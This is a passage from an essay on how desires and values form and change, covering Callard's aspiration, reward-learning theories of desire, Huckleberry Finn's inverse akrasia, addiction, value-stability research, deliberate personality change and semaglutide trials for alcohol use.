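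Thomason thinks this makes the idea of value too moral. In 1975 the singer Lemmy Kilmister said that his band, Motörhead, would be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world, and that if they moved in next door, your lawn would die. They could work towards that by turning up their amplifiers and practising until they played faster and more raucously. It is hard to say what is good about being the dirtiest band, but their fans evidently found something good in it.

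Callard could accept Motörhead as a case of aspiration, since there is more to value in life than virtue, but the gangster is a harder case. A boy who joins the Mafia may be dimly attracted by its code of silence, copy older men and feel ashamed when violence sickens him. He goes through the same stages as Jane, and he cannot tell that there is no value at the end for him to learn. If Callard will not call this aspiration, she needs another word for what he and Jane have in common. It is also too simple to say he learns nothing of value, because he may learn loyalty and courage from people who put both to terrible use.

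The distinction affects whom Callard holds responsible. She thinks people deserve credit for good values to the extent that they acquired them by aspiring, and blame for bad ones when they culpably failed to aspire to something better. Her example of failure is Alcibiades, a politician in Plato's *Symposium* who is ashamed of his life whenever he listens to Socrates but goes back to it as soon as he leaves. Callard thinks he is pursuing both wisdom and fame and has not tried hard enough for wisdom. Wolfson doubts that he is trying at all. Alcibiades offers Socrates sex in exchange for wisdom, and when Socrates suggests that they think things through together, he only complains of being turned down. If he feels shame but no attraction to philosophy, it is less clear that he could have tried harder.

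Other people try hard and still stop. Callard left classics for philosophy and never became the classicist she had been trying to be. She still seems to have had a good reason to translate all that Greek. It must have come from what she could already see in the texts and the likelihood of finding more, rather than from the approval of a later self who never existed. People can also give up because they have learned something. Wolfson mentions abandoning projects of this kind on realising that they held no interest at all, which nobody could have known without trying.

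Wolfson's main complaint is that Callard's aspirants so rarely enjoy themselves. Wolfson quotes the classicist Myles Burnyeat, who said in a reading of Aristotle that people fully learn that skiing is enjoyable only by trying it and coming to enjoy it. Chocolate and her teacher's approval could keep Jane in her seat, but they probably would not have made her love music if she had never enjoyed a single piece.

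## Desire as a product of reward learning

If Jane came to love music, it was probably because she found some of what she heard rewarding in a way that chocolate and her teacher's approval could not replace. Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), make this kind of response the basis of all desire. On their theory, a person desires something for its own sake when her brain's reward system treats it as a reward. Second-order desires do not outrank other desires merely because they are about desires. If the meat-eater wants for its own sake to lose her taste for meat, her reward system treats losing it as a reward, just as it treats bacon as one.

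In the technical sense used here, a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning, the kind by which a shy boy learns to speak up in class. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, a beginner at dancing, steps back as his partner approaches and sees her smile. If his brain responds with a learning signal, he becomes more likely to step back at that moment next time. He probably wants the smile as a sign of her approval, which he wants for its own sake.

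The signal is brief, but Juan wants his partner's approval even when he is asleep. Schroeder therefore says the desire is a lasting arrangement in the brain that would produce the signal if Juan perceived or thought that he had it. Schroeder compares the desire to a light bulb wired to a switch, which is still a light bulb when it is off. Desires usually cause action and pleasure, but on this theory neither is essential to them.

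The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that learning-based theories of desire are at first sight the least plausible, because they imply that a creature could have desires even if it could neither move nor feel. Arpaly and Schroeder can answer that they are looking for whatever in the brain causes the actions, feelings and thoughts we associate with desire, and that what they find may surprise us. But the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Schroeder's earlier book, *Three Faces of Desire*, points out that his argument equates two senses of "reward": something that reinforces behaviour, and something a person gets that she desired. If something can be a reward in one sense but not the other, a theory of what reinforces behaviour need not be a theory of desire.

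### The learning signal

The reward system constantly compares the reward it expected with the reward it receives, and the difference is the learning signal. Suppose a woman who expects nothing from miso soup tries it, and it turns out to be worth 10 units of reward to her. Suppose also that her brain corrects its expectation by half of the signal each time. (The numbers are invented.)

| Bowl | Expected | Received | Signal | New expectation |
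|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | +10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | +5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | +2.5 | 8.75 |

The signal shrinks as she comes to expect the soup. If the fourth bowl is worth nothing to her, the signal is −8.75 and her expectation falls to about 4.4.

The signal can also occur before the reward arrives. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes an experiment from 1992 in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first their dopamine activity jumped when they received the juice. Once they had learned the task, it jumped when the light came on and did not change when the juice arrived. To cover this, the calculation has to include changes in what the animal expects:

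signal = reward received now + reward now expected later − reward expected a moment ago

In a trained monkey, the prediction error is 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 when the light comes on and 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 when the juice arrives. The juice is as rewarding as before, but the monkey already expects it and learns nothing more from it.

This suggests two ways for a person to acquire a new final end. She may try something and find it rewarding in itself, as with the soup. Or she may come to want something for its own sake that was at first only a sign of a reward. A girl might enjoy ice hockey at first only because it means an evening with her mother, but still care whether the team wins years after her mother's death. Pober notes that people can come to desire such cues intrinsically, and cites the philosopher Peter Railton for an account of how. But association cannot be the whole explanation, since most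 cues remain mere signs. The monkeys, for example, would presumably lose interest in the light if the juice stopped coming.

On this account, a person can acquire a final end that doesn't follow from the ends they already have, which Callard's dilemma seemed to rule out. The woman can decide to order the soup, but not how rewarding it will be. The regress of origin stops at things nobody chose to find rewarding, such as food, warmth and company.

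### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's 1884 novel, Huck Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets out to report him. But when two armed men ask who is on the raft, Huck lies to protect Jim, and then feels that he has done wrong. *Praise, blame and the whole self* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 1999) calls this *inverse akrasia*. Akrasia is acting against one's own judgement, and it is inverse when the action is right and the judgement is wrong.

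Huck seems to deserve praise, though he disapproves of the desire that moved him. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that this counts against any theory that locates a person's real self in her reflective judgement or higher-order volitions. They think praise and blame depend on how well the motive is integrated into the whole personality, meaning how deep it is and how little it conflicts with other deep beliefs and desires. A passing whim to be merciful would reveal little about Huck, but a concern for Jim that kept shaping what he noticed and did would reveal more than the opinions about slavery he had picked up from his neighbours.

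In their later book, they add that Huck deserves praise only if he has the right motive. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they take Huck to want everyone to be treated with respect, for its own sake. If his only motive were never to hand over a friend, he would not deserve praise, because the same motive would have led him to protect a friend who was planning a murder.

Huck is a clearer problem for Watson's early theory, which relied on judgement, than for Frankfurt's. Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter giving Jim up, then tears it up, deciding to go to hell instead. He still thinks he is doing wrong, but he has committed himself, and Frankfurt could say that Huck now identifies with his loyalty to Jim. Frankfurt couldn't give that reply for the scene with the armed men, where Huck means to turn Jim in and finds that he cannot.

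Another objection is that Huck's kindness in that scene is not under his control. Metapsychology's review of Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* imagines him saying that he doesn't want to be nice to Jim and just can't help it. But being unable to do something may reveal what a person cares about, as Frankfurt thought when he wrote about love. Frankfurt also required the person to endorse the inability, and Arpaly and Schroeder's case depends on denying that this is necessary.

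In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) argues that the novel, especially its ending, does not support the lessons philosophers have drawn from it. In the last chapters Jim is locked in a shed, and Huck goes along while Tom Sawyer delays the rescue to make it more like an adventure story. A boy with a deep desire to see everyone treated with respect should have objected more. Arpaly and Schroeder could make their point with a made-up example instead, but Huck's behaviour shows how hard it is to judge the depth of a motive from one good act.

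Huck's disowned desire is also a good one, which affects how readily people see it as his own. Imagine a boy brought up by abolitionists who reports a runaway in a moment of contempt and is ashamed of it ever after. Many people would be slower to say that the contempt was the real him, as Knobe's findings would predict. Arpaly and Schroeder can treat both boys alike by asking how deep the motive was. Huck's case therefore shows that a disowned desire can be more a person's own than the wish to be rid of it, but not that it usually is. The meat-eater's taste for bacon, for example, may be less deep than her objection to it.

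### Cares

The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada agrees that reflection does not determine who a person is, but he thinks the self consists of her cares. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* counts Sripada among the philosophers who would praise someone like Huck because his action shows what he truly cares about, whether or not he endorses his motive. For Sripada, someone who cares about a thing is motivated to promote it for its own sake, wants to keep caring about it, tends to judge it worthwhile, and responds emotionally to how it fares.

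Sripada's account separates cares from cravings better than the reward theory does. A smoker's reward system may respond strongly to cigarettes, but she does not worry about their welfare as she does about her son's. If both attitudes are intrinsic desires, a reward theorist can say that one is stronger or better integrated than the other, while Sripada can say that only her attitude toward her son is the kind that makes her who she is.

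Sripada lists several signs of caring, one of which is a second-order desire, the wish to go on caring. Huck may not have this wish, since he thinks he would be a better boy if he cared less about Jim. So either he does not fully care about Jim, or someone can care without showing every sign on the list. The second seems right, because a woman who wishes she could stop loving her ex-husband may still love him.

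### Addiction and the size of a desire

With ordinary food, the learning signal fades as expectation catches up with reward. Addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine system directly, so the signal can continue even when the person fully expects the reward. Suppose a drug is worth 10 units, like the soup, but never lets the signal fall below +2. Expectation passes 10 and keeps rising by 1 with every dose. Fifty doses later it is near 60, although the drug is still worth only 10. *The Freedom to Choose and Drug Addiction* (Montague, 2014) proposes a computational model in which addicts have an abnormal signal of this type.

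This creates a difficulty for Arpaly and Schroeder, who think that people deserve blame according to what they intrinsically desire and how strongly. They compare a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine with one who does it to watch a football match. Most people would condemn both but think slightly better of the first. It is hard to see why the addict would deserve less blame if his desire for cocaine is as strong as his behaviour suggests.

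They answer that the addict's desire for the drug is smaller than it looks. In the example, the desire corresponds to the 10 units he receives. The other 50 come from a faulty expectation, which adds force to the desire without being part of it. They also think addicts act partly from habit.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is unconvinced. People can often stop a tic once they notice it, but noticing an addiction does not weaken it, and cruelty is no more excusable when it is habitual. It is also unclear why craving should count as something added to a desire, since strong, unsatisfied desires normally feel like cravings. The reviewer suggests instead that the addict's desire overwhelms his self-control, whereas the football fan presumably had a weaker desire but lacked self-control.

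That explanation is more natural, but it is a problem for the idea that all desires are of one kind. Self-control seems to depend on the prefrontal cortex and not on the dopamine system. The reviewer wonders whether some intrinsic desires come from judgements about what is best, regardless of reward, and whether these are the desires that guide self-control. If so, the meat-eater's wish to lose her taste for meat might help govern her behaviour in a way that the taste does not.

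### Wanting what turns out to disappoint

Pober would still explain desire by the reward system, but would tie it to the reward the system expects rather than the reward it registers on receipt. In one example, Marge is sure she will hate frogs' legs, but she tries them to be polite and loves them. In another, Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. If a desire depends on what the reward system registers on receipt, Marge wanted frogs' legs all along and Homer did not want the Milky Way. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge wanted anything that tastes like chicken and did not know that frogs' legs do. Pober thinks it is simpler to say that Homer wanted the bar and that Marge did not yet want the frogs' legs.

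His main argument is that a desire has to move someone to act before she gets what she wants, and the response to getting it comes too late for that. He therefore identifies a desire with the reward system's standing tendency to respond to signs that a reward is coming.

Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected this option because expectations can be true or false and desires cannot. Pober replies that a belief that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and a desire that it be sunny there have the same content, and that they differ in what the person should do about a mismatch with the world. If it rains, she should give up the belief, but if she had a machine that controlled the weather, she could use it to satisfy the desire.

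On Pober's theory, the addict's desire is closer to 60 than to 10, so Arpaly and Schroeder's excuse for the addict fails, though Pober expects there are other excuses. Both theories depend on unsettled neuroscience. Pober acknowledges that Berridge and Robinson, whose data he uses, do not think these brain structures compute expected and received reward.

Ordinary speech seems to allow for both theories. Homer could say that he wanted the Milky Way and also that it wasn't what he wanted. He bought it because of what he expected from it, and he may not buy another because it disappointed him. Eating the bar satisfied Homer's desire but didn't satisfy Homer. Tooming, in *Desire's Own Reasons*, uses this difference to explain what counts as a reason for or against having a desire. Tooming thinks that people have a reason to want something when some fact about it explains why getting it would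 satisfy them, and that desires normally grow or fade in response to such facts.

People can sometimes learn whether something would satisfy them without getting it. Tooming cites evidence that cravings for a food grow when people imagine what is appealing about it and shrink when they dwell on what would disappoint them, and that people become more willing to help someone after vividly imagining doing so. This learning happens largely without any second-order desire. Tooming also argues that second-order desires could not provide the standard for judging desires, since they would need a standard of their own. His standard is whether the desired thing would satisfy the person, and he accepts that it has limits. If hurting people would satisfy someone, the desire to hurt them meets the standard, and the reasons against having that desire must come from elsewhere.

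In *Review of In Praise of Desire*, Koi raises a similar worry. People can learn to want whatever their surroundings reward, and nothing in the reward system distinguishes an authentic desire from one that circumstances have imposed. Mele's Beth, whom a dean brainwashed into loving philosophy, may have the same reward system as Ann, who came to love it in the ordinary way. Koi suggests that Arpaly and Schroeder could accept this and say that authenticity depends on further facts, such as the person's history. This reply is reasonable, since a theory of what desires are need not also say which ones are authentic, but it leaves the question of identification unanswered.

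### Whether craving is irresistible

Frankfurt's three addicts give in to their craving every time. Pickard (2024), in *Craving for drugs*, lists Frankfurt among the philosophers who have thought craving irresistible, and argues that it can be resisted. The most striking evidence that craving is irresistible came from rats that could give themselves unlimited cocaine by pressing a lever. They neglected food and water, and 90 per cent died within three weeks.

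Pickard points out that persistence alone does not show that a desire is irresistible, because the desire must also explain the behaviour. To test whether it does, researchers let a rat eat its fill of a food, or make it associate the food with nausea, and then see whether it presses the food lever less often. A rat that presses less was pressing because it wanted the food, while one that presses as often as before was responding to a cue out of habit. Rats first press because they want the food, but after long training they press out of habit. A rat that never stops pressing may therefore not have a very strong desire. The cocaine rats also had few alternatives, and in later experiments most rats chose sweetened water over cocaine when they could have either.

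Human drug use also responds to alternatives. The psychologist Gene Heyman's 2009 book *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* cites national surveys in which most people who had once been dependent on an illegal drug no longer were. Many had quit by about age thirty, usually without treatment, and often because of pressures from work, money or family. Some clinics get patients to abstain for longer by giving them modest vouchers for drug-free urine samples, which could not work if the patients' cravings were literally irresistible.

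It doesn't follow that quitting is easy. In *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, Holton and Berridge (2014) look for a position between the two. They accept that an addict's brain differs in important ways and that his desire for the drug comes to operate independently. But people who cannot control their dopamine system may still control how it affects what they do, just as they can decide how to act on what they see even though they can't choose how things look.

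Frankfurt's account of the unwilling addict is mostly consistent with this evidence. Even if the addict could have resisted, he still acts on a desire he does not want to act on, which makes his will unfree in Frankfurt's sense. But the evidence makes it less plausible that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. It is a bigger problem for Frankfurt's account of the willing addict. Frankfurt said that this addict's will was not free because he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be, which is probably untrue of most real addicts.

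Pickard also distinguishes three kinds of craving: one that cues set off, one focused on a goal, and one based on attachment. If some people are attached to a drug and would miss it as they would miss a companion, their craving has some of the features of caring about something. It might then be more their own than Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict or the view of craving as a faulty signal suggests.

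### Imagined approval

In two 2025 posts, *Social drives 2* and *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed an explanation of why people have second-order desires. He starts from the fact that wanting something usually makes a person more likely to get it. Someone who wants sweets therefore has a reason to go on wanting them, so people's second-order desires might be expected to match their first-order ones. Yet people often want sweets and wish they didn't.

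Byrnes hypothesizes that the human brain has an innate "Approval Reward". People find it rewarding when someone they like or admire feels good about them and, more faintly, when they imagine this. When people think about their own desires, they see themselves from outside, so a desire seems good or bad depending on how it would look to the people they admire. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, he will think of walking as what he really wants and of reading as an urge he gives in to. If his friends were bookish, he would see the two the other way round.

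Byrnes's account is speculative. He says that, as far as he knows, science has not yet identified the groups of neurons it requires. One commenter on the *6 reasons* post objected that the idea could be stretched to cover almost any action and that it was unclear what would count against it. Some cases can also be explained without approval. If the meat-eater cares about pigs, she already has a reason to want to lose her taste for pork, whether or not anyone would approve. Byrnes allows for other sources of such desires, and his hypothesis is most useful where a wish seems to serve nothing else the person wants, as with Wolfson's suspicion that Jane only feels guilty about not loving music.

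It would also explain Huck's conscience. He disowns his sympathy for Jim because he judges himself as his town would, and the town approves of slavery. But approval does not always make people conform to those around them. Another commenter recalled Adam Smith's view that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, so they imagine how an impartial spectator would judge them. That spectator could take into account facts that Huck's neighbours refused to acknowledge.

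The meat-eater can ask whether she would still want to lose her taste for meat if nobody she admired cared about animals. Byrnes would expect her to find this hard to answer, because he thinks even people who rebel against everyone around them usually have someone else in mind they want to impress.

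## Can people change their desires and values on purpose?

Suppose the meat-eater decides that she would still want to lose her taste for meat even if nobody she admired cared about animals. The theories disagree about how she could lose it. If values are judgements, a good argument should change them, and her desires should follow. If they are policies, she can adopt a new one today, though her feelings may take longer to change. Chang would expect a commitment to make a difference only where her other reasons don't settle the matter. Frankfurt thought that nobody can start or stop loving something by deciding to, though changing one's circumstances sometimes helps. Callard would expect a new value to take months or years of practice. Arpaly and Schroeder would expect her desires to change with what her reward system learns, whether or not she approves. Strawson's argument is compatible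 with any amount of change, so no prediction follows from it.

The research covers several kinds of state that are easy to confuse. An appetite is a recurring urge for something such as alcohol or meat, and researchers measure it by asking people about their cravings and tracking what they consume. A personality trait is a tendency to think, feel and behave in a certain way, such as being sociable or easily upset. A rated value is the importance a person gives, on a questionnaire, to something like tradition or helping others. None of these is a final end, which is something a person wants for its own sake. Someone may rate helping others as very important because she cares about them or because she wants them to like her, and her score would be the same in both cases.

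### When tastes only seem to change

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) defended their view that tastes are stable. They argued that people ultimately want things they produce for themselves from purchases, time and skill, such as the enjoyment of music, rather than the purchases themselves.

The amount of appreciation *M* that a listener gets from music depends on the time *t* she spends on it and on her skill *S*:

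*M* = *M*(*t*, *S*)

Each hour of listening to music adds to a listener's skill, and more skill lets her get more appreciation from each hour. Suppose, for illustration, that a beginner needs four hours to get the appreciation a practised listener gets in one, and that her time is worth £15 an hour. Practice then cuts the price of that appreciation from £60 to £15. She listens more because music has become cheaper for her, while her taste for it stays the same. Heroin has the opposite effect. Each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, so the price of euphoria rises. A user who won't accept much less euphoria will take more and more heroin and still get less euphoria than before.

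Stigler and Becker explained habit by the cost of making decisions. Suppose a shopper looks for the cheapest butcher and then goes back to him for *r* purchases before she looks again. If a search costs *C*, the meat costs *p*, and the price she pays rises by a fraction *δ* with each purchase, her total costs are lowest when, roughly,

*r* = √(2*C* / *δp*)

Suppose looking for a new butcher takes time worth £10 to a shopper, her meat costs £5, and her current butcher's price rises by 1 per cent with each purchase. She should buy from him twenty times before searching again, and her neighbours might think she was loyal to him. On this account, advertising changes what a buyer believes a product will do for her but does not change what she wants. Older people are slower to take up new ways because they have fewer years to benefit from learning them.

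The meat-eater might learn to cook lentils well, move near a good vegetarian restaurant or read that bacon is bad for her heart. Any of these would lead her to eat less meat, and her friends might say her values had changed, but her final ends could be the same.

Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and recommended it for its usefulness. Its defenders can always attribute a change in behaviour to some unmeasured skill or knowledge. It is also odd to say that Jane, Callard's music student, wanted music appreciation just as much before she had heard any music worth appreciating.

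One of their examples suggests a way to tell the difference. They point out that jewellery, large cars and expensive furs can all provide social prestige. If a woman who buys jewellery would be just as happy with a car, she wanted the jewellery for its prestige. By the end of her course, Jane would probably refuse to exchange her season ticket for golf lessons, even if she expected to enjoy the golf as much. Frankfurt said that a lover accepts no substitute, and her refusal would be some evidence that music has become a final end for her.

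### How much values change when nobody is trying

Many psychologists who track people's values over time use Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. In one of Schwartz's questionnaires, people read short descriptions of a person, such as someone who thinks it's important to help those around her, and rate how much that person is like them.

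A common measure of change is *rank-order stability*, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the earlier positions do not help predict the later ones. It does not capture change that everyone shares, so if everyone in a country came to value security more by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1.

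*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) followed 270 young adults for eight years. The correlations between their earlier and later scores on each value averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. If the scores follow a bell curve, then of two participants picked at random, the one who at first cared more about a value such as tradition had about a 74 per cent chance of still caring more four years later. In the second period the chance was about 78 per cent. Teenagers' values change more. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, the correlations over three years ranged from 0.30 to 0.56, which corresponds to chances of about 60 to 69 per cent.

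Some of this movement is measurement error, because people answer the same questionnaire slightly differently each time. If a scale had a reliability of 0.75, scores from two occasions would correlate at about 0.75 even if nobody's values had changed. The figures for young adults may therefore understate how stable their values are.

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, found that value priorities were highly stable over three years among nearly 4,000 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75. The exception was women's conservation values, which include security and tradition. The stability of these values peaked at about fifty and then declined. Three years is a short part of a life, but Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German datasets that covered 18 and 26 years, according to *Age and gender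 differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. They found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than before.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three sources of such change that Schwartz suggested: events like wars and economic crises, the physical decline of old age, and life events such as marriage or retirement. People often choose to marry or have children, but they seldom do it to change their values. And when people's values stay the same, it may be because they never tried to change them. These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether people can change their values on purpose.

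People may also underestimate how much they will change. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson called this the *end of history illusion*. They asked more than 19,000 people how much their personalities, values or preferences had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. Forty-year-olds, for example, reported more change since they were thirty than thirty-year-olds predicted they would undergo by forty. People also said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago.

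This compares some people's memories with other people's predictions, so people exaggerating how much they have changed could explain part of the gap. For personality, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check. In it, 887 Americans estimated how much various things change between the ages of 15 and 90, and rated personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else. In data from 166,971 people in four countries, average changes in traits were as large as those in life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often larger.

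So people seem to underestimate how much personality changes. But Wright and colleagues think the mistake may be specific to personality, which would not fit a general illusion that one has finished changing. They did not ask about values. They also suggest that some people see self-improvement as uncovering who they were always capable of being. Such people might change a good deal without counting it as a change of personality.

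### Changing a trait

According to *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, about 60 per cent of young adults across many countries want to change their personality. Most research on whether people can do this concerns the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, the opposite of emotional stability).

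Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley described two 16-week experiments in *Volitional personality trait change* (2015). People who began with the goal of increasing a trait tended to report an increase in it and in the everyday behaviour that goes with it. The experiments also tested two exercises meant to help. One had no benefit, but the other, which trained people to plan exactly what they would do and when, made the changes larger. The researchers could assign the exercises at random but not the wish to change, so some people who wanted to be more sociable may already have been growing more sociable.

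In a 2019 study by Hudson and colleagues, 377 students could take on weekly challenges designed to move them towards the traits they wanted. A shy student might agree to start a conversation with someone new. Over 15 weeks, students who completed more challenges saw their traits change more. Accepting challenges without completing them didn't help. This roughly fits Aristotle's view that people form their characters by what they do.

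Mirjam Stieger and colleagues published a larger trial in 2021, in which 1,523 people chose a trait to change and used a coaching app for three months. Those who started at once changed more than those on a waiting list. By their own account, people who wanted more of a trait rose by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant above about 70 per cent of the group's starting scores, and people who wanted less fell by 0.58. Friends, relatives and partners also saw an increase of 0.35, but did not reliably notice the decreases. In the trial's protocol, *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change*, the researchers had called it an open question whether such changes last. These changes were still present three months after the coaching ended.

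The friends' reports matter because someone who has worked for months to become calmer has a motive to think she has succeeded. Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, checked self-reports against a test of automatic associations, which is less open to wishful answers. They gave 165 adults, aged 19 to 78, eight weekly sessions on coping with stress and getting on with people, and followed them for a year. The participants came to describe themselves as more emotionally stable and more outgoing, and the older ones changed as much as the younger ones. On the association test, they changed in extraversion but not in emotional stability. This analysis did not compare them with people who had no training, so it cannot show how much the sessions contributed.

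Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues (2025) point out in *What explains personality change intervention effects?* that the gap between how a person is and how she would like to be can close because she improves or because she accepts herself. In a trial that measured only the size of the gap, either outcome would look like a success. Similarly, Frankfurt's unwilling addict could resolve his inner conflict by overcoming his craving or by ceasing to mind it.

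Traits can also change when nobody is trying to change them. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) combined 207 studies, mostly of treatment for psychological problems, and found an average change of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* notes that most of this change came in the first few weeks, before levelling off. Such quick change may partly reflect recovery, since a person whose depression lifts will score lower on neuroticism and may only be returning to her level before the depression.

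People can probably change their traits deliberately by a moderate amount, but this may not change their values. Cohen's Mafioso could use the app to become more conscientious and apply that trait to collecting his debts, without changing what he values.

### Values that someone else sets out to change

In 2014 Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv published three experiments that tried to make people care more about helping others. Some of the 142 students, from the United States and Israel, did exercises that reminded them of the importance of helping and led them to persuade themselves of it. The rest did exercises about how flexible personality is. The first group came to rate benevolence as more important. In one experiment they were also more willing to volunteer, and in another the higher ratings lasted at least four weeks.

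The students may have rated benevolence higher only because it was fresh in their minds, though their willingness to volunteer suggests the effect went a little further. Claudia Russo and colleagues reviewed experiments of this type in 2022 and concluded that such tasks can change how people rate their values, but researchers know much less about how long the effects last.

According to *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, the psychologist Milton Rokeach thought people's values were likely to change only when they saw a conflict between those values and their idea of themselves. In experiments in the late 1960s, he showed students that people like them ranked freedom well above equality, and suggested that such students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Many were unhappy to find that this applied to them. They moved equality up, and more than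 a year later they still ranked it higher than students who had not been through the exercise. Korsgaard's theory would lead us to expect this, because the students changed their rankings after learning something unwelcome about themselves rather than anything new about equality.

Arguments can change behaviour too. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer ran an experiment, published in 2020, with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Half studied the ethics of eating factory-farmed meat, and half studied charitable giving. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the first group agreed that eating such meat is wrong, compared with 29 per cent of the second. The researchers also had campus restaurant receipts for some of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and stayed at 52 per cent in the second. In a later study with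 730 students, the same researchers again found that students bought less meat after such a class.

The effects of a single talk can last. Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave some students a talk on how eating meat affects the climate and health, then tracked what they ate on campus. Over three years, these students chose meat about 5.6 percentage points less often than students who had heard a different talk.

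These results give some support to Watson's early theory, since some students acted on the reasons they heard. But they do not show that anyone's final ends changed. A student who already objected to needless suffering could learn how farms keep pigs and give up pork without changing her values, as in Jeffrey's model. This is even more likely for the talk on climate and health, because most people already want to be healthy. The class also changed more students' opinions than their lunches, which fits Scanlon's example of the forgetful husband who has to remind himself that his wife's feelings matter.

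None of the participants in these experiments had set out to change, either. A researcher or teacher chose the direction. The meat-eater could give herself the same treatment by signing up for the class or writing an essay on what pigs feel, and Leibniz thought people do similar things constantly when they choose their books and friends. We can't tell from these experiments whether the treatment would work less well on someone who knows its purpose, or better because she wants it to work.

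### Changing an appetite with a drug

Semaglutide is a medicine for diabetes and obesity that imitates a gut hormone. Addiction researchers became interested in it when patients taking it for other reasons said they felt less like drinking. Three randomised trials have since compared it with a placebo in people with alcohol use disorder, who have trouble controlling their drinking. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) and *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) report trials of weekly injections. *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (AJMC, 2026) describes Joseph Schacht and colleagues' trial of daily tablets.

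| | Hendershot: injections, 9 weeks | Klausen: injections, 26 weeks | Schacht: tablets, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48, not seeking treatment | 108, seeking treatment, all with obesity | 50, seeking treatment, all overweight or obese |
| Heavy drinking days | Fell more than on placebo | Fell more than on placebo | Fell more than on placebo |
| Everyday craving | Fell more than on placebo | Fell more than on placebo | Fell more than on placebo |
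| No clear difference from placebo | Number of days with any drinking | Days without alcohol; smoking | Craving at the sight of alcohol in the laboratory; average drinks per day |

Before the 26-week trial, participants drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points on semaglutide and 26 on placebo, a difference of 13.7 points after Klausen and colleagues adjusted for participants' starting levels. Craving, measured on a 30-point scale, fell by 9.2 points on semaglutide and 6.1 on placebo. A blood test that detects drinking showed the same pattern, so the result does not depend only on what participants reported. The large improvement on placebo may be due to the therapy both groups received, the weekly visits, or the fact that people often seek help when their drinking is at its worst.

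The trial by Hendershot and colleagues is the most interesting for the theory of second-order desires, because it excluded anyone seeking treatment or trying to cut down. The participants' craving fell anyway. The drug evidently works without the person wanting to change, which is what Arpaly and Schroeder would predict if it acts on the reward system. In the other two trials, people came to the clinic because they wanted to change, and that wish presumably helped to keep them in treatment. A person can therefore change an appetite on purpose by seeking treatment, even though the wish has no direct effect on the appetite.

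What the drug does is less certain. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, point out that people might drink less because they feel full or sick. In the longest trial, nausea affected 57 per cent of people on semaglutide and 7 per cent of those on placebo. Klausen and colleagues think nausea is an unlikely explanation, because it was mostly temporary and the effect on drinking continued. Side effects and weight loss can also reveal who is getting the real drug. In the trial of tablets, people on placebo were better at guessing what they were taking than people on semaglutide. Five people on placebo left the 26-week trial because they had got a semaglutide prescription elsewhere.

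Singh and Das add that no randomised trial has shown any benefit lasting after people stop taking the drug, and the longest trial collected no data on drinking after week 26. If the craving returns when the injections stop, the desire may never have gone away. If a desire is like Schroeder's light bulb, semaglutide may only keep the switch off. That may be enough for someone who wants to drink less, but the meat-eater who thinks it callous to enjoy bacon might not be satisfied if she would enjoy it again a month after her last dose.

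### When a strong wish fails

Many gay people have wished, like Larry in Alicorn's post, that they were not gay. Some spent years in therapy or religious programmes trying to change, often because their faith condemned their desires. In 2009 a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed 83 studies of attempts to change sexual orientation and concluded that lasting change was uncommon. Most people remained attracted to their own sex and did not become more attracted to the other. Some stopped having sex or stopped calling themselves gay, but their attractions did not change. The task force also found evidence of harm, including depression and suicidal thoughts.

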